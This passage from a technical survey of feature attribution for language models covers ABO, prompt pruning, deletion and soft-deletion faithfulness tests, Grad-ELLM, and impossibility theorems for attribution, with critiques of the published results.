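The first term falls as the target becomes more likely. In the second, σ turns each bias into a number between 0 and 1, so higher biases make the term larger. The researchers set λ between 0.1 and 1.

ABO scores can differ from attention weights, as in the three-token head. The head's output is 0.57. Adding 1 to B's attention logit raises the output to 1.19, while adding 1 to A's lowers it to 0.31 and adding 1 to C's lowers it to 0.34. ABO would therefore raise B's bias and lower the other two, giving A a low score even though it has 70% of the attention.

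Zhang and colleagues tried separate biases for each head and layer, but these made the search less stable and did not improve the scores. They also left the original attention weights out of the score, because those weights partly reflect a token's position and the structure of the text.

Lowering every bias by the same amount reduces the penalty without changing the attention weights, so the loss has no minimum. The scores must therefore depend partly on the random starting values and on when the search stops. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results vary between runs, which they attribute to the irregular shape of the loss.

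A high bias also shows that more attention to a token would help the target, but not that the model used the token. Suppose a model knows from training that Paris is the capital of France, and the prompt repeats this in a footnote that the model hardly attends to. More attention to the footnote could still make "Paris" more likely, and ABO would then give the footnote a high score. The researchers call the scores causal by construction, but the scores measure an effect in a modified run.

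### Pruning a prompt by score

ABO also led in a second test, which, unlike the password test, doesn't depend on shares of the total. The researchers took questions about Wikipedia articles from LongBench, a collection of tasks with long inputs, and removed tokens from the prompt, starting with the lowest-scoring ones. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3 14B after they removed different proportions of the tokens.

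| Accuracy | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 59.0% | 45.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradient norm | 80.5% | 79.6% | 41.0% | 10.1% |
| AT2 | 82.1% | 81.2% | 56.0% | 36.2% |
| ABO | 82.3% | 81.7% | 65.1% | 51.2% |

With half the prompt removed, gradient norm scored only 2 points below ABO. Gradient norm had barely distinguished relevant from irrelevant text in the password test, but here its ranking was good enough to identify which half of the prompt was safe to remove. ABO had a large advantage only when very little text remained, when the order of the top tokens matters most. The pruning results therefore support ABO's ranking, but don't show that the older methods are useless on long prompts.

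Missing evidence probably doesn't fully explain the low numbers on the right. The researchers describe the questions as multiple-choice, so an accuracy of 0% is worse than guessing. Heavy pruning may have destroyed the question or the instructions as well as the article, so a method could do well partly by keeping the question and instructions.

Zhang and colleagues also used attention biases to correct mistakes. In one arithmetic problem, 20% of a dance class take contemporary dance and 25% of the remaining students take jazz. A small reasoning model calculated 25% of the whole class, and a bias on the word "remaining" led it to the right answer. The same approach fixed 45 of 50 problems that the model had misread. The researchers chose the words by hand, knowing what the model had overlooked. The experiment therefore shows that attention biases can steer a model, but it doesn't show that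 ABO's scores would have found the right words.

### Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Deletion tests need no assumption about which text is relevant, because they delete tokens according to their scores and measure how the output changes. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output's probability when the tester removes the highest-scoring tokens. Sufficiency compares the output's probability given the full input with its probability given those tokens alone. Suppose a model gives "Negative" a probability of 0.9 for a film review. If removing the three highest-scoring words lowers this to 0.4, their comprehensiveness is 0.5. If those three words alone give 0.8, they are nearly sufficient.

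A deletion test does the same at many points instead of one. An insertion test does the reverse, adding the tokens back in order from highest score to lowest.

For language models, Nguyen adds that the test should change only the tokens that could receive a score and should measure the same target that the scores explain. If the target is a whole answer, the tester should recompute the probability of the original answer, because letting the model write a new one tests something else.

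In *Grad-ELLM*, Huang and Chan (2026) ran deletion and insertion tests on film reviews and yes/no questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They removed or added 5% of the tokens at a time and tracked how often the predicted answer changed. On Mistral, attention had the best average for deletion, at 0.302, compared with 0.252 for Integrated Gradients and 0.238 for random scores. For insertion, where lower is better, the result was 0.143 for attention and 0.224 for random scores. Plain gradients did slightly better than attention, at 0.140.

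### Soft deletion and the number of words kept

A test that removes a fixed number of tokens doesn't account for how far apart their scores are. If the top three words score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, they are treated the same as three words that score 0.9 each. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed soft deletion, which randomly masks parts of each token's embedding in proportion to its score. *ReAGent* (2024) applied the idea to models that generate text.

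In Huang and Chan's version, a token's score is the probability of keeping it, and the embeddings of the other tokens become zero. If "boring" scores 0.9 and "the" scores 0.1, the sufficiency test keeps "boring" in nine out of ten random versions of the text and "the" in one. The comprehensiveness test reverses these probabilities. The two measures are

soft sufficiency = 1 − (shift when keeping high-scoring tokens) / (shift when zeroing everything)

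soft comprehensiveness = (shift when removing high-scoring tokens) / (shift when zeroing everything)

The shift is the Hellinger distance between the model's predictions for the original and the changed text. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Soft sufficiency is set to 0 if the formula gives a negative number.

Huang and Chan noticed that both measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, favour methods with high average scores. A method that gave every token a score of 1 would keep the entire text in the sufficiency test and remove all of it in the comprehensiveness test. It would score 1 on both tests, a perfect score for sufficiency, without distinguishing between tokens.

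The effect was large. For IMDb film reviews with Llama, soft deletion kept an average of 62 words with Grad-ELLM, the researchers' own method, and 80 with random scores. It kept between 18 and 21 with the gradient methods and 17 with attention. Random scores came second on soft sufficiency with 0.132, behind Grad-ELLM with 0.138 and ahead of every established method in the comparison. The gradient methods all scored just under 0.09, and attention scored 0.052.

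*Noiser* (2025) adds soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness together to get a single faithfulness score, which rewards a high average twice.

Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same expected share π of the tokens. It raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. Suppose one method gives two tokens scores of 0.64 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.7. For π = 0.5, the first needs a power of ½, which turns its scores into 0.8 and 0.2. The second needs a power of about 3.4, which gives 0.7 and 0.3. Both methods now keep one token on average, and the order of their scores hasn't changed.

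The result of the corrected test still depends on how far apart a method's scores are, as well as on their order. The first method keeps its highest-scoring token 80% of the time and the second only 70%, so clear distinctions between tokens improve a method's result if they are right and worsen it if they are wrong. The researchers repeated the test for 19 values of π, from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random versions of the text for each, and reported the area under the curve.

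### Grad-ELLM

Grad-ELLM combines attention with gradients. For each token i in a layer, it computes

scoreᵢ = max(0, λᵢ × (g · vᵢ))

Here vᵢ is the token's value vector and g is the gradient of the target's logit with respect to the attention block's output. Their product estimates how much the value vector raises the target's logit, and λᵢ is based on the token's attention. If λᵢ were the ordinary attention weight, the tokens in the three-token head would score 0.07 for A, 0.60 for B and 0 for C, whose negative contribution the method sets to zero.

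The researchers replace the attention weights with attention logits rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, without applying the softmax. With attention logits of 10, 5 and 0, the softmax gives the middle token a weight of 0.007, but rescaling gives it 0.5. Many more tokens then get substantial scores, which is why soft deletion kept so many words with Grad-ELLM.

This step can hurt the ranking. On Llama, ordinary attention weights raised Grad-ELLM's average deletion score from 0.269 to 0.284 and also improved its insertion score. On Mistral, they made almost no difference.

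Grad-ELLM took 0.32 seconds per film review on Llama, compared with 6.45 seconds for Integrated Gradients and 45.2 seconds for Value Zeroing, which sets a token's value vectors to zero and measures the effect.

### Results after the correction

The table shows the corrected scores, averaged over five datasets. Higher is better. DeepLIFT is a propagation method that divides the difference between the output for the real input and the output for a reference input.

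| Method | Llama, sufficiency | Llama, comprehensiveness | Mistral, sufficiency | Mistral, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
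| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |

No method scores best in every column. All of them beat random scores on sufficiency, but their results are so close that the test hardly distinguishes them. On comprehensiveness, several do no better than random. For Mistral on SST2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, random scores had the highest comprehensiveness.

Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead on Llama comes from one dataset. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, the methods scored between 1.56 and 2.40, while no score on the other four datasets was above 0.82. A score above 1 means that removing the high-scoring tokens changed the prediction more than zeroing the whole input did, so the measure no longer has a clear meaning on BoolQ. With BoolQ included, attention is just below random scores on Llama. Without it, Value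 Zeroing averages 0.568, attention 0.567, Grad-ELLM 0.550 and random scores 0.502.

The design of the comparison also favored Grad-ELLM. The method can combine scores from 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers, and for each dataset and model the researchers picked the number that did best on the same measures they used to compare the methods. This choice alone could explain Grad-ELLM's lead of only 0.003 over DeepLIFT on Mistral.

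In a further test on Llama 3.1 70B, attention had the highest average sufficiency (0.619), compared with 0.601 for Integrated Gradients and 0.510 for random scores. Attention ranked second on comprehensiveness, with 0.416 to Grad-ELLM's 0.420.

Averaging over π obscures weak results when few tokens are kept. On SST2 with Llama, most methods did better than random on sufficiency when 50% to 65% of the tokens remained. Huang and Chan conclude that attribution scores beat random ones only when more than half the text is kept. They suggest that the model may need context to do the task at all, or that the methods misorder the top few words.

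The first explanation fits the sufficiency test better than the comprehensiveness test. In the comprehensiveness test, π sets the expected share of tokens removed, so the methods that beat random scores only from π = 0.6 upward did so when less than half the text remained on average. Either way, a user who looks only at the two or three darkest words in a heatmap relies on the part of the ranking that these results support least.

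### Recomputed and frozen attention

In the results above, the model recomputed its attention after each change to the text. Huang and Chan also ran the test with the attention weights frozen at their values for the original text.

Freezing the attention changed the ranking. Grad-ELLM stayed first in comprehensiveness on Mistral but fell to seventh of nine on Llama, where Value Zeroing came first. On sufficiency, gradient times input and DeepLIFT beat attention on both models by about 0.01. The researchers conclude that some heavily attended words have little effect on the output, as expected of attention sinks.

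The same cause may explain why attention does better when the weights are recomputed, since removing a sink shifts the attention it received to other tokens. A user who plans to edit the prompt needs the recomputed version, because the model will recompute its attention for the edited text. The frozen version suits someone who wants to know what information the model took from each token in the original run.

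Both versions set embeddings to zero, so they share the usual objection that the model never saw such inputs in training.

### An impossibility theorem

Experiments like these can't show whether a method would also work on other models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general limit for methods that include Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The theorem concerns someone who wants to use the scores to predict how a model's output would respond to changes in one input near its present value. It has four conditions:

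- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline.
- The method is linear. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.
- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question.
- The model could be any member of a rich class, which includes functions with the behaviour in question near the input and a simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

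Under these conditions, no rule based on the scores can reliably distinguish two behaviours, such as an output that rises with the input and one that falls. If a rule correctly identifies the first behaviour at least 90% of the time for every model that has it, it will be right at most 10% of the time for some models with the second. Guessing the first behaviour at random 90% of the time, without looking at the scores, would do just as well.

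Three functions with a baseline of 0 and an input of x = 2 show why.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Integrated Gradients score | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

With only one input, completeness requires its score to equal the output's total change of 1, whatever the function does near x = 2. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that raising the input would raise the output. The score can also be zero even when the output is sensitive to the input, because a function can rise and then fall back to its baseline value.

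The plain gradient distinguishes the three functions, with slopes of ½, 0 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always detect whether an output is sensitive to small enough changes in an input. For larger changes it can fail badly. Lowering x from 2 to 0 reduces all three outputs by 1, which is exactly the Integrated Gradients score, but the three slopes don't show this shared reduction. The theorem shows that the score measures the change from the baseline rather than the effect of small changes, not that the score is wrong.

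The theorem doesn't cover incomplete or non-linear methods, which include gradient norm and raw attention weights, but it doesn't show that these work either. It is also a worst-case result over all the models in a class, so Integrated Gradients may still be informative about a particular trained model. The theorem is therefore compatible with Nguyen's finding that Integrated Gradients scores beat random orders in most deletion tests. The theorem also doesn't apply directly when a token is either present or absent, as in ContextCite. The proof uses continuous inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to discrete inputs only if they have more than a few possible values.

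The problem also occurs with simple functions. For the family axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that with some baselines a complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained neural networks on eight tabular and image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to that input. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on the tabular data, but on images no method did much better than guessing. The experiments did not include language models.

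Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model many times with the relevant changes to the input. A developer who wants to know whether "can't eat eggs" affects the quiche recommendation could replace it with several other restrictions and compare the answers. This takes more runs than a heatmap, but each run directly tests the effect the developer is asking about. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that every attribution method depends on assumptions, such as the choice of baseline, and that users should report them with the heatmap.

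A separate result, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), concerns retrained models. Suppose two inputs always carry the same information, and two equally accurate models each rely on a different one. A faithful ranking has to differ between the models, so a single ranking for both must either be wrong about at least one of them or leave the two inputs tied. The paper includes a proof checked in the Lean proof assistant. Averaging the scores over many retrained models gives the two inputs equal credit, but the average no longer describes any one model. This conflict doesn't arise when explaining a single prediction of one fixed model, because the ranking has to be faithful only to that model.
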